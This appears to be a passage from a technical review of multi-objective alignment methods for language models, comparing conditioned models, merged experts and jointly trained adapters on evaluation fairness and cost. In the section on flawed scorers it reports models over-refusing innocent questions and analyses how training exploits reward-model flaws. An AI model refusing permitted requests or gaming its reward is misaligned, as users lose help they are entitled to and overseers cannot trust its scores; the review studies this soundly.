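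The lemma matters only if no model can score 1.0 on the easy region and 0.5 on the hard one. Such a model would have the higher average under every sampling distribution, so the developer wouldn't have to choose. If separate policies can reach those two scores, both models in the table have a sharing gap of 0.2, the first because it falls short on the hard 10% and the second because it falls short on the other 90%. Training for the worst case moves the loss from one region to the other but, in this example, doesn't reduce it.

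### A stronger KL penalty

A conditioned model that reads the weighting imperfectly will have some behaviour that is the same for all users. Lee and colleagues show that the KL penalty holds this shared behaviour back more than it holds back an expert. The best policy for a helpfulness expert is proportional to

π_ref · exp(r₁/β).

A policy that ignores the weighting effectively trains on the average weights instead. If the sampling distribution treats two objectives alike, these are (0.5, 0.5), and the best policy is proportional to

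π_ref · exp((0.5r₁ + 0.5r₂)/β).

Helpfulness now counts half as much relative to the penalty. To restore its strength, the developer has to halve β, or divide β by M if there are M objectives.

Suppose β = 0.2, and one of two equally harmless responses scores a point higher on helpfulness. The helpfulness expert multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁵, or about 148, while the shared policy multiplies them by e^2.5, or about 12. If the better response leads by a point on both objectives, both policies multiply the odds by 148. The penalty therefore limits the shared policy no more than the expert when every reward model values an improvement equally. The shared policy also does as well as a policy trained for (0.5, 0.5), which has the same weights.

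The result is exact only for a model that ignores the weighting completely, and a model that follows it perfectly needs no correction. Lowering β improved MAESTRO's fronts, which suggests MAESTRO follows the weighting imperfectly. But Lee and colleagues also raised the target for total KL divergence in those runs, so some of the gain may come from letting the model move further from its starting point.

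### Do objectives pull parameters in opposite directions?

The usual reason to expect a large sharing gap is interference, where objectives push the same parameters in opposite directions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, measured this directly and built a training method around it. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each response has ratings from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. The method has four stages:

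1. Assign each pair of responses to the quality on which the preferred response has the largest lead. Balance the groups, which leaves 5,457 pairs in each.
2. Train one adapter on each group with DPO, giving more weight to pairs with a large lead.
3. Merge the adapters one parameter at a time. Keep the largest fifth of each adapter's changes, let their sum decide the sign, and average the changes that have that sign. An adapter counts for more where its change matches the direction that improves its own quality.
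4. Train the merged adapter on all the groups for one more pass, using DPO and a penalty for departing from the experts' averaged predictions.

The table compares average scores on five benchmarks. "Best shared model" is the highest-scoring of four methods, including ordinary DPO, that train one set of parameters on all the data. "Averaged experts" is a plain average of the four adapters with no further training.

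| Base model | Ordinary DPO | Best shared model | Averaged experts | MAPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.1 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.3 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.5 | 46.2 |

MAPES ranked first on all four models with about as many updates as DPO, although it scored below the base model on a few individual instruction-following tests. The averaged experts matched the best shared model on the two larger base models, despite having only three quarters of the training.

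The evidence from gradients is more mixed. At the start of training on Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and Lee computed a gradient for each of four qualities, the direction of parameter change that would most improve it. The cosine between gradients was positive for every pair of qualities, ranging from 0.39 for helpfulness and instruction-following to 0.61 for helpfulness and honesty, with a mean of 0.51. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.) But on about 71% of the individual parameters, the four gradients did not all have the same sign.

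The 71% mostly reflects having four gradients rather than severe conflict. If the gradients were unrelated, they would fail to agree on 87.5% of parameters. With normally distributed values and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, they would still fail to agree on 60%. The positive cosines matter more, because one step can then improve all four qualities at once. If the gradients have equal lengths and every cosine is 0.51, a step in their average direction improves each quality about 80% as fast as a step of the same size made for that quality alone. Kim and Lee warn that the measurements don't show that improving one value must hurt another. However, the four qualities don't include harmlessness, which probably conflicts more sharply with helpfulness, and conflict could grow later in training.

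Outside language models, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gradients for pairs of objectives conflicted in 30% to 55% of training steps. Despite these conflicts, the paper attributes the failure of conditioned policies mainly to adding the objectives together too early in each update, rather than to limited capacity. If a response does much better than expected on one objective and much worse on another, the two signals nearly cancel, and the algorithm learns little from either. The paper proposes processing the objectives separately for longer while still training a single conditioned policy.

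### What the MAPES controls show

Kim and Lee also removed parts of the pipeline on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2 |
| MAPES merge with no further training | 35.7 |
| MAPES merge, then ordinary DPO | 46.4 |
| One adapter instead of four | 46.0 |
| Plain average of the experts | 46.4 |
| Full MAPES | 49.0 |

Merging alone left the model worse than before alignment. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, which compares responses to difficult requests, fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Ordinary DPO then recovered 10.7 of the 13.3 points between the raw merge and the full method. But a plain average of the experts scored just as well without further training, so much of this recovery only repaired damage caused by the merging rule.

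The penalty that keeps the merged adapter close to the experts added the last 2.6 points, mostly on instruction-following. Honesty rose by 3.3 points, only two questions on a test of 61.

The comparison between one adapter and four comes closest to testing separate training, and separate training came out 3 points ahead. It isn't a clean test, because using a single adapter also removes the merging step and the group of experts to learn from.

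The finished MAPES model has only one adapter, although MAPES is often described as a case for separate parameters. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, this adapter nearly matched each expert on instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness, and fell clearly short only on truthfulness. One set of parameters could hold most of what the four experts had learned, so the results support training objectives separately more than they support keeping separate parameters afterwards.

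### Keeping objectives in different directions

Another way to reduce interference is to reserve different directions of change for different objectives within one model. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains for one objective at a time. After training an adapter for harmlessness, it uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that contribute most to the adapter's effect. It then trains for helpfulness, projecting each update so that it is orthogonal to those directions.

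The paper's main theorem concerns a safety score g, where higher is better. It assumes that the gradient of g lies entirely in the protected directions, so an update Δθ outside them affects g only through its curvature. It concludes that

g(θ + Δθ) − g(θ) ≤ ½ λ ‖Δθ‖²,

where λ is the largest curvature in the unprotected directions. This limits how much the safety score can rise, but a developer needs a limit on how far it can fall. The theorem also assumes that the curvature is never negative, which is the wrong way round for a score near its maximum.

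The argument works if g is a loss to be minimised. Suppose the safety loss is 10x² + 0.1y², and the model starts where that loss is lowest, at (0, 0). Helpfulness is best at (1, 1), but moving there raises the safety loss by 10.1. Moving only along y, to (0, 1), raises it by 0.1, exactly as the bound allows. Protecting safety in this way limits the gain in helpfulness to the part that depends on y.

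Even with this correction, the theorem doesn't quite describe the method, because it defines protected directions by the curvature of the safety score, while OrthAlign takes them from the adapter's singular values.

OrthAlign still performed well. With Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, it gave harmless responses 88% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 70%, for an average of 79.0. The best competing method averaged 72.6 and ordinary DPO 69.4.

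Reversing the training order tests the guarantee more directly. When Lin and colleagues trained for helpfulness first and harmlessness second, helpfulness was the protected objective, but its win rate still ended at 62%, compared with 77% after DPO on helpfulness alone. In the usual order, harmlessness ended at 88%, compared with 90% after training on harmlessness alone. The updates therefore interfered far more in the reversed order.

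The method allows some loss of the first objective's reward by design. It gives the second objective as many directions as possible while the first keeps a set share of its reward, apparently about two thirds. In another experiment, increasing the number of directions for helpfulness from 12 to 26 lowered the rate of harmless responses from 94% to 81%.

Orthogonal updates also can't resolve a conflict between the responses that users want. OrthAlign produces a model with a fixed balance, so if one user wants full instructions and another wants a refusal, the model can't satisfy both.

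### Specialists that developers turn into one model

Many developers now train specialists and then combine them, usually through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A single student model generates a response, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to those of the relevant specialist. Unlike averaging parameters, this corrects the student on its own responses.

Developers often cite interference between skills as the reason for training separate experts. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes separate experts for reasoning and for agentic tasks, in which a model acts through tools, because training on both together can cause conflicts. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) adds that training on one skill after another can make the result depend on the order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says that good performance across several domains was hard to achieve with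 joint reinforcement learning, even though the balance between domains could be tuned. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses twelve.

These are explanations of a design choice, not matched comparisons. Two other projects suggest that joint training is still useful. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026), a model trained on all tasks together was a strong generalist but fell short of the best possible performance in some areas. The developers kept it as the student and distilled the specialists into it. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), each specialist was best in its own domain and behind the others elsewhere. The two strongest specialists overall, one for reading text in images and one for operating graphical interfaces, had started from models fine-tuned on many domains.

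*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) directly compares separate and joint training on skills. Its researchers train specialists from one base model, each with reinforcement learning on its own task, and distil them into a single student. They also train another model on a shuffled mixture of the same tasks, using the same recipe for each. This design suits the comparison, and the paper focuses on a limitation of the distilled student.

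However, skills differ from weightings. A model can learn to treat a maths problem and a request for code differently because the prompts are different, but two users with different weightings can send exactly the same question and need opposite answers. Beam is the closest case among these projects. Its developers trained one expert for reasoning and agentic work and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. But *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the type of task determines which expert teaches the student. Helpfulness and safety share an expert, so any conflict between them stays within a single set of parameters.

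In all these projects, users get one model at the end. The Solar developers aim for a student that matches all twelve specialists, and accept that it probably won't surpass them. This would make little sense if they thought a single model lacked the capacity to do this. As with MAPES, they expect the benefit to come from separate training, which doesn't settle whether users with different weightings need different parameters at run time.

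### Is a per-weighting policy an upper bound?

With unlimited training and the same model class, a conditioned model cannot score higher on a weighting w than a policy trained only for w. Fixing w in the conditioned model's prompt makes it a policy for w, and V*(w) is by definition the best score such a policy can reach.

LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, mixes two adapters, so it can make changes to the base model that a single adapter of the same rank can't. A separate policy with only one adapter is therefore not an upper bound for LambdaMix.

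With a fixed budget, a model trained across many weightings can outperform a separate policy trained for just one of them, even at that weighting and even when both belong to the same policy class. What the shared model learns at other weightings can improve its responses at this one, and a run on a single combined reward can get stuck or stop early.

*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) presents IterativeRS, which merges single-objective experts every m steps, much like MapReduce LoRA. With simple gradient updates, merging after every step is the same as training one policy on the weighted sum, so the method ranges from MORLHF to Rewarded Soups, which merges only once, at the end of training. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using three equally weighted reward models and merging the experts every 40 steps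 during 160 steps of training.

| Method | Faithfulness | Summary quality, first model | Summary quality, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, trained for equal weights | 0.653 | 0.578 | 0.386 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.673 | 0.581 | 0.430 |
| IterativeRS | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.440 |

On all three rewards, both merging methods beat the policy trained for exactly this weighting, which was therefore not at V*(w). But the comparison gave merging an advantage, because Rewarded Soups trained three experts for 160 steps each, and both merging methods kept the best of seven sets of merging weights. IterativeRS also had the highest average reward when generating molecules (merging every 4 steps) and DNA sequences (merging every 8 steps). An intermediate amount of sharing can therefore work better than either extreme.

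If separate policies can fall this far short of V*(w), a conditioned model that matches them may also be well below it, so matching them doesn't show that the sharing gap is closed. Beating them shows only that the conditioned model was trained more effectively.

### An experiment that would settle it

The first step is to test whether a good set of shared parameters exists, separately from whether reinforcement learning can find it. A developer could train separate policies for eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, each until its scores stop rising, then distil all eleven into one conditioned model of the same size, using the weighting in the prompt to select the teacher policy. Developers already use this method for skills.

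If the student matches its teachers, including on new prompts, one set of parameters can serve those eleven weightings. Comparing it with separate policies trained for weightings in between would show whether it had learned the whole range or only those eleven. If the student falls short, the developer can repeat the distillation with a higher adapter rank. If the shortfall shrinks as the rank rises, that suggests the student lacked capacity; if it stays the same, the problem is more likely in the distillation.

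The second step is to train another conditioned model directly with reinforcement learning, using the same base model, data, adapter rank and β. If the distilled student does well and this model doesn't, the loss comes from training. Training longer, changing the sampling distribution and lowering β would then show how much each contributes. Every comparison needs several runs because the largest of eleven differences is sensitive to noise.

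A test that needs less compute is to train two copies of a finished conditioned model for the same number of extra updates, one at a single weighting and the other across all weightings. If the first copy ends up much better at that single weighting, the original model could still improve there, but more training across all weightings didn't achieve that improvement. Repeating the test at higher adapter ranks would show whether extra capacity removes the difference.

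## Why published comparisons disagree

HoE reports that separate experts outperform conditioned models. MAESTRO reports that a conditioned model outperforms merged experts, and LambdaMix reports that jointly trained adapters outperform most methods of both kinds. All three results could be right, because each paper compares its own method with a different set of alternatives.

| | HoE | MAESTRO | LambdaMix |
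|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Mainly Llama 2 7B, also Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B |
| Objectives | 14 in the preprint, in groups of two, three and five | 5, in groups of two and three | 6, in pairs |
| Scorers | Public reward models, answer checks, some GPT-4 judgements | Public reward models, plus a second set for testing | Public reward models, rule-based checks, a language-model judge |
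| Expert-based rivals | Rewarded Soups, MOD, MORLHF at a few weightings | Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups, MORLHF at eleven weightings | Five kinds of merging, HoE, separate policies at five weightings |
| Conditioned rivals | Rewards-in-Context | Rewards-in-Context, Panacea | Weighting in the prompt, Panacea, MOC, PRISM |
| Repeated training runs | None reported | Five | None reported |

None of the three compares HoE with MAESTRO. The main conditioned model that Li and colleagues tested against HoE was Rewards-in-Context, which learns by imitating responses instead of by reinforcement. Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO against merged experts but not against HoE's routers.

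Differences in base models and reward models can't explain all of the disagreement, because HoE and MAESTRO both use Llama 2 7B and the same three public reward models on the assistant task. Methods also tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. For example, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea both beat Rewarded Soups on assistant objectives in their own papers, but not in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

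### Tuning and replication

Li and colleagues made two choices that favour HoE. They set the maths adapter's scaling factor from test results, and they added a router for two-objective problems "based on the evaluation result". If a developer tries five equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest test score, that score will be about 1.2 standard deviations too high on average. This bias can't explain the large rise in maths accuracy, but it could explain a lead of a point or less. The comparison was otherwise fair. Rewarded Soups and MOD used the same single-objective models as HoE, and Li and colleagues ran an automated search for the best settings for two of the merging methods.

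The main choice in MAESTRO's comparison was to run Bone Soups without its final extrapolation step, which favours the conditioned model because that step had helped in the original experiments. Lee and colleagues had a sound reason for dropping it, since the released code tuned it on overlapping data, but they could have tuned it on separate data instead. However, MAESTRO also produced the better front at each of three learning rates, so its lead over Bone Soups doesn't depend on a single favourable learning rate.

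Lee and colleagues had more trouble with MO-ODPO, which puts the weighting in the prompt and trains on pairs of responses. Google's researchers had reported a wide front for the method. Lee and colleagues wrote their own version and tried several learning rates, sampling distributions and values of β, but still got nearly the same scores at every weighting. Training for up to four epochs (passes through the data) raised the scores slightly but didn't spread them out.

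Lee and colleagues suggest that MO-ODPO needs a starting model whose responses already differ on both objectives, since otherwise the weights never change which response the training data marks as better. This seems hard to reconcile with their own measurements, in which the harmlessness and helpfulness scorers ranked 74% of response pairs in opposite orders. If the rate is similar for pairs of responses to the same prompt, changing the weights should often change which response is preferred. The collapse may therefore have more to do with training a small adapter than with the starting responses. The original MO-ODPO experiments used a larger model, trained all its parameters and ran for longer. Lee and colleagues describe the collapse as a property of their setting and leave MO-ODPO out of the main tables. The omission doesn't affect MAESTRO's lead over merged experts, but it removes a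 strong conditioned model from the comparison.

LambdaMix's comparison favours jointly trained adapters in several ways. Karouzos and Aletras gave every adapter a rank of 8 by default, so each separate policy had one rank-8 adapter while LambdaMix had two. A set of five policies does store more adapters in total, as they point out, but each user's response comes from only one of them.

One of their controls suggests that this matters. On safety with Qwen3.5-9B, they trained a version of LambdaMix only for equal weights, which makes it essentially a separate policy with two adapters. Each of its results covers an area of at least 0.80. The ordinary separate policy for equal weights, trained with the same algorithm for the same number of updates, covers 0.73. Steering can't explain this difference because neither policy learned to steer.

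Besides the extra adapter, the starting values may be a cause. LambdaMix draws the starting values of each matrix A with a standard deviation of about 0.20, compared with 0.02 in Karouzos and Aletras's version of Panacea. Their optimiser, AdamW, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Since the adapter adds BA to the model, a given change in B has a larger effect when A is larger. So LambdaMix may have moved further from the base model in 500 updates than some of its rivals.

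The conditioned model in the same comparison also had an unhelpful prompt, which listed the weights beside unexplained labels such as "pku_helpfulness" and "ifeval_constraint". MAESTRO's prompt describes each objective in a sentence. When Lee and colleagues removed those descriptions, the front lost coverage at its ends.

HoE was also at a disadvantage. Karouzos and Aletras built their version from two rank-8 adapters and a merge of the two, so that every method used the same reinforcement learning. The original HoE compresses fully trained models into adapters of rank 128 or more. Their version still beat LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B in both tasks.

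### Scorers that reward the wrong thing

A method can also win by learning the quirks of the reward models used in training. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still had the best front on both datasets, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context learns to match its responses to target scores from particular reward models, so it probably depends on those models more than the other methods do.

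The new scorers also exposed a flaw in one of the old ones. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models trained on the HH-RLHF dataset refused innocent questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded these refusals, while the new one penalised them. Under the new scorers, the part of every method's front that favours harmlessness therefore got worse on both objectives. The researchers trust the BeaverTails results more because the prompts in that dataset really are harmful, so refusing is usually right.

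An expert trained on a single objective has the strongest incentive to exploit a flaw like this. Suppose refusing the yogurt question gains one undeserved point for harmlessness and loses three points for helpfulness. With weight w on harmlessness, the weighted score changes by

w − 3(1 − w) = 4w − 3,

so refusing pays only when w is above 0.75. With β = 0.2, the best policy trained only on harmlessness multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 148. The best policy for equal weights divides them by 148.

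A conditioned model is also rewarded for over-refusing when a user asks for pure harmlessness, but Rewarded Soups uses the over-refusing expert to build the model for every other weighting. If the developer multiplied the experts' predictions, as MOD does, a perfectly trained helpfulness expert would give refusals a low enough probability to cancel the problem. Averaging the experts' parameters doesn't guarantee this.

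The evidence doesn't show that expert-based methods are affected more in practice. Lee and colleagues say that the flaw affects every method equally, and the method that lost most under the new scorers was a conditioned model. Bone Soups trains its experts on mixtures, so its advantage over Rewarded Soups is consistent with the argument, but a better position on the front would explain that advantage just as well.

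HoE and LambdaMix have less protection against this problem. HoE used the same reward models for training and evaluation, although GPT-4's judgements broadly agreed with the scores on two datasets. LambdaMix's most convincing results are on maths, where a program checks whether the answer is correct and follows the instructions, so there is no learned scorer to exploit.

### How much the objectives conflict

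Some pairs of objectives are a poor test of whether a method can steer. Lee and colleagues measured the rank correlation between pairs of scorers on responses from the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. A correlation of −1 means that two scorers rank the responses in exactly opposite orders, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| Objectives | Dataset | Rank correlation | Response pairs ranked in the same order |
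|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | −0.66 | 26% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | −0.65 | 26% |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | −0.43 | 36% |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | −0.35 | 38% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | −0.19 | 44% |
| Summary quality (DeBERTa scorer) and faithfulness | Reddit posts | −0.19 | 44% |

MAESTRO's hypervolume exceeded that of Bone Soups by 12% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and by 27% for humour and helpfulness, but by only 0.5% on summaries. With the DeBERTa scorer, even separate policies get similar results, so we can't use it to distinguish a method that steers well from one that ignores the weighting.

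Lee and colleagues attribute the short fronts on summaries to the lack of conflict between the objectives, but that may not fully explain them. Suppose the starting model's scores on two objectives are normally distributed with equal spread and correlation ρ. For the best policy under a KL penalty, moving all the weight from one objective to the other changes each average score in proportion to 1 − ρ. The value of 1 − ρ is 1.65 for harmlessness and helpfulness and 1.19 for the summary objectives, so the summary front should be about 72% as long as the harmlessness and helpfulness front.

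The width is also proportional to the variance of the scores, so the front would be much narrower if different summaries of the same post got similar scores. The measurements seem to compare responses to different prompts, which can't show whether they do. Training changes how a model answers a given prompt, so a better test would score several responses to each prompt.

The choice of objectives also affects HoE's results. HoE beat Rewards-in-Context most clearly when both objectives measured the quality of a summary, while Rewards-in-Context did best against HoE on helpfulness and harmlessness, the objectives that conflict most. However, Rewards-in-Context did badly on those two objectives in MAESTRO's comparison, so conflict can't be the only reason the rankings differ.

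Response length may also matter. Lee and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens, while LambdaMix's safety test allowed 1,024. A short limit disadvantages any method whose helpfulness score depends on long, detailed answers.

### What the metrics miss

Changing the reference point can change which method has the larger hypervolume. Suppose one method produces a balanced result of (7, 7), and another produces two extremes, (10, 3) and (3, 10). With a reference point of (0, 0), the extremes have the larger hypervolume, 51 to 49, but with (1, 1), the balanced result does, 36 to 32.

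Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any method got on each objective, so adding one bad method to the comparison can change how the others rank. Karouzos and Aletras fix the point in advance, at −9 on both safety scores. This avoids the problem, but the point is so far from the actual results that the untrained Qwen3.5-9B covers 78% as much area as LambdaMix.

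Span is the difference between a method's highest and lowest average scores on an objective as the weighting changes. A large span means that the weighting affects the score, but it can do so harmfully. On maths with Qwen3.6-27B, HoE's accuracy varied by 77 percentage points and LambdaMix's by 48. HoE's accuracy must therefore have dropped to 23% or lower at some weighting, while LambdaMix's never fell below 47%. HoE had the wider front but the smaller hypervolume (0.82 compared with 0.89) because its extra range consisted of worse answers.

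Karouzos and Aletras also count reversals, steps where an objective's weight goes up but its average score goes down. Eleven weightings give ten steps, so a model that ignores the weighting should have about five reversals per objective from noise alone. On safety with Qwen3.5-9B, Panacea had five on each objective. HoE had five on helpfulness and three on harmlessness, and LambdaMix had one on helpfulness and none on harmlessness.

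Averages can still hide reversals in individual responses. On a question about manipulation techniques in marketing, LambdaMix's answer with all the weight on helpfulness scored 8.0 for helpfulness and 7.8 for harmlessness. Its answer with equal weights scored lower on both, at 5.7 and 5.8.

Comparing methods by their score on the worst-served weighting favors MAESTRO, whose adversary trains the model on low-scoring weightings. Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served weightings, and warn that a model can make this gap small by ignoring the user's weighting. For example, a model that always scores (7, 7) has no gap, but users at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would do better with policies that score (9, 2) and (3, 9), respectively. On summaries, Rewards-in-Context had the smallest gap but a lower hypervolume than MAESTRO.

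### A comparison from outside both camps

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested sets of trained experts and trained conditioned models against methods that need no training. The researchers have their own method to promote, but it is neither of these trained types.

MATO runs one unchanged language model several times for each token, once with a description of each objective in the prompt. It then multiplies the resulting predictions, much as MOD does with trained experts. For each objective, it also keeps a running total of how much more likely the description made the words chosen so far. An objective with a low total gets more weight for the next token:

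new weight ∝ user's weight · exp(−total/τ).

If the objectives start with equal weights, τ = 1 and the totals are 2 and 1, the second objective's weight rises to 73%. Further adjustments to the probabilities strengthen the combined effect.

The researchers compared the methods on helpfulness and humour with Qwen3-8B. MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD produced smooth, evenly spaced fronts, but their scores were generally lower than those of methods without training. Describing the objectives and weights in the prompt gave high but poorly spread scores. MATO's scores were also high, and much better spread.

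The trained methods may have scored lower because they were poorly tuned, or because fine-tuning pulled a recent model towards the weaker responses in an old dataset. Either is more likely than the explanation Luo and colleagues suggest, that the test data differed from the training data, since both sets came from HH-RLHF and the reward models were the same. Luo and colleagues also say that trained methods are more likely to exploit flaws in the reward models, but that should have raised those methods' scores.

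This comparison can't settle the dispute between experts and conditioned models, because it ranks the trained methods only as a group. It does show that the base model matters. Prompting had little effect on the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B that MAESTRO's experiments started from, but it is a strong baseline with Qwen3-8B. A trained method that doesn't also beat prompting may not be worth training.

### A fair test

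A fair test would compare HoE, Bone Soups, MAESTRO, LambdaMix and separate policies, with MATO and a well-written prompt as baselines that require no training. The researchers would first reproduce each method's published result in its original setting. If a replication failed, as happened with MO-ODPO, they would fix it or leave the method out rather than count the failure as evidence that the method performs worse.

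All the methods would use the same two recent base models and generate the same total number of responses during training. Each user's response would come from adapters with the same total rank, so a separate policy would get one rank-16 adapter if LambdaMix got two of rank 8. Every method would get the same number of trial runs to tune its settings, including its adapters' starting values. The researchers would choose settings on validation prompts and use the test prompts only once, after fixing every setting.

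The objectives should include one pair that conflicts strongly, one that conflicts moderately and one that a program can check. The researchers would measure the conflict beforehand on several responses to each prompt. They would train with one set of reward models and evaluate with another, and would also use human judges and a set of harmless questions to detect needless refusals.

Each method would need at least five training runs. The main result would be each method's weighted score at the eleven usual weightings and at several in between, with the variation between runs. Hypervolume could supplement this if the researchers fixed the reference point before seeing any results. Reporting each weighting separately would show mixed outcomes that a single total would hide, such as experts scoring higher at the ends of the front and a conditioned model scoring higher in the middle.

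## Training, storage and serving costs

If several approaches score about equally well, cost can decide between them. The biggest cost difference comes from how the number of training runs grows as a developer adds objectives.

### How many weightings there are

On the usual grid, a weighting divides ten tenths among M objectives. To count the possibilities, write the tenths as ten dots in a row and insert M − 1 bars to separate the objectives. With three objectives, ••••|•••••|• stands for (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Every arrangement of the dots and bars gives a different weighting, so the total is

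C(M + 9, M − 1) = (M + 9)! / (10! · (M − 1)!).

This gives the earlier figure of 1,001 weightings for five objectives, and 92,378 for ten. With M objectives and a step of 1/k, the number of weightings is C(M + k − 1, M − 1), so halving the step to 0.05 raises the total for five objectives to 10,626.

The table shows how many training runs each approach needs on the original grid.

| Approach | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 5 objectives |
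|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per weighting | 11 | 66 | 1,001 |
| One expert per objective | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| HoE, including its single-objective models | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| One conditioned model or jointly trained adapters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row overstates what a developer would do in practice, because a good policy also serves nearby weightings. The last row doesn't show that a LambdaMix run of fixed length covers the weightings more thinly as objectives are added. A run generates 32,000 responses, which is about 2,900 for each grid weighting with two objectives but only 32 with five, although the model also learns something about other weightings from each response. HoE's coverage also thins out, since it has one merged adapter and one router whether there are three objectives or five.

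### GPU hours

Lee and colleagues measured training time for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, using A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MORLHF, eleven policies | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

Training one MORLHF policy or one Rewarded Soups expert took about 9.3 GPU hours. MAESTRO took slightly less, so even a developer who wanted only the (0.5, 0.5) weighting would save no time by training a separate policy. At 9.3 GPU hours each, policies for the whole grid of weightings would take about 610 GPU hours with three objectives and 9,300 with five.

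These figures compare fixed training recipes, not the training each method needs to reach a given quality. MAESTRO used one pass through the data for all weightings together, while MORLHF used one for each. If a conditioned model needed five passes to match separate policies, it would take about 45 hours and break even with separate training at the fifth policy.

The table also leaves out tuning. A developer who trains a conditioned model with three different sampling distributions and keeps the best spends about 27 hours instead of 9. MAESTRO's adversary is meant to make this search unnecessary. Bone Soups needs a search for its training weightings, which may be why Lee and colleagues give only a minimum figure for that method.

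Hardware matters as well as hours. He and colleagues fine-tuned their conditioned 7-billion-parameter model, MOC, on a single A6000, a workstation GPU.

Training separate policies together could cost less than Lee and colleagues' figures suggest. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system that passes the data for several adapters through the frozen base model at once, then applies each adapter to its own share. *tLoRA* (2026) describes a similar system for adapters with different ranks and batch sizes. Such systems use memory and GPU time more efficiently, but the developer still has to train each of the eleven policies on its own set of responses.

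### Responses and stored parameters

Karouzos and Aletras count sampled responses and adapter parameters instead of hours. Their figures are for Qwen3.5-9B with two objectives.

| Method | Training runs | Responses | Adapter parameters | Weightings served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2M | any |
| Weighting in prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6M | any |
| Averaged experts | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2M | any |
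| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9M | any |
| Separate policies | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1M | 5 |

Every run has 500 updates of 64 responses, so the number of responses is 32,000 times the number of runs. This count gives HoE's router stage the same weight as a stage that trains a whole adapter, and it does not include elapsed time.

Storage hardly matters for five separate policies, which together add less than 0.4% to a model with 9 billion parameters. But 1,001 adapters of the same size for those five objectives would take 6.6 billion parameters, almost three quarters as many as the base model.

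The original HoE has much larger adapters. For three objectives on Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues report 7.64 billion stored parameters, of which HoE trains 8 million. That total matches a base of 7 billion plus four adapters of 0.16 billion each. An adapter that covers every linear layer has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, so 0.16 billion corresponds to rank 64. But Li and colleagues recommend rank 256 in the published version, and four adapters of that rank would have about 2.6 billion parameters.

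### When the single-objective models already exist

The figure of 8 million trained parameters for HoE excludes the single-objective models. Lee and colleagues point out that these models account for HoE's training cost. A developer who has to train them needs 96,000 responses in Karouzos and Aletras's setup, three times as many as for LambdaMix.

If both models already exist, HoE only has to train the router, which takes 32,000 responses, the same as LambdaMix. Rewarded Soups then needs no training, compared with almost 9 GPU hours for MAESTRO. If one of the two models is missing, the developer has to spend about 9.3 hours training it, and Rewarded Soups loses its advantage.

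The saving therefore depends on having a suitable model for each objective, all trained from the same base. This is more likely for maths or code, where developers publish specialised models, than for a company's own safety rules.

### Adding an objective

Suppose a developer adds humour to helpfulness and harmlessness. With separate policies, the eleven existing ones still serve users who put no weight on humour, but the other 55 weightings on the grid need new policies, which would take about 510 GPU hours. Rewarded Soups needs one new expert. MAESTRO needs another full run to cover all three objectives properly, although changing only the prompt gives a partial front. LambdaMix also needs another run because its adapters learn to work as a mixture. Training one expert takes about as much compute as one MAESTRO run, so the main advantage of separate experts here is that the old ones don't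 change.

Li and colleagues claim that HoE's existing experts stay valid when the developer adds a third objective and extends their weightings with a zero, so that (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). This is correct for a weighted sum, because the third score is multiplied by zero and the same policy still has the highest total.

But that policy may no longer be on the Pareto front, because training with zero weight on humour doesn't distinguish between policies that tie on the other two objectives. The old expert could easily score (7, 7, 2) where another policy scores (7, 7, 6). A user with weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would then get a weighted score of 6.0 instead of 6.8.

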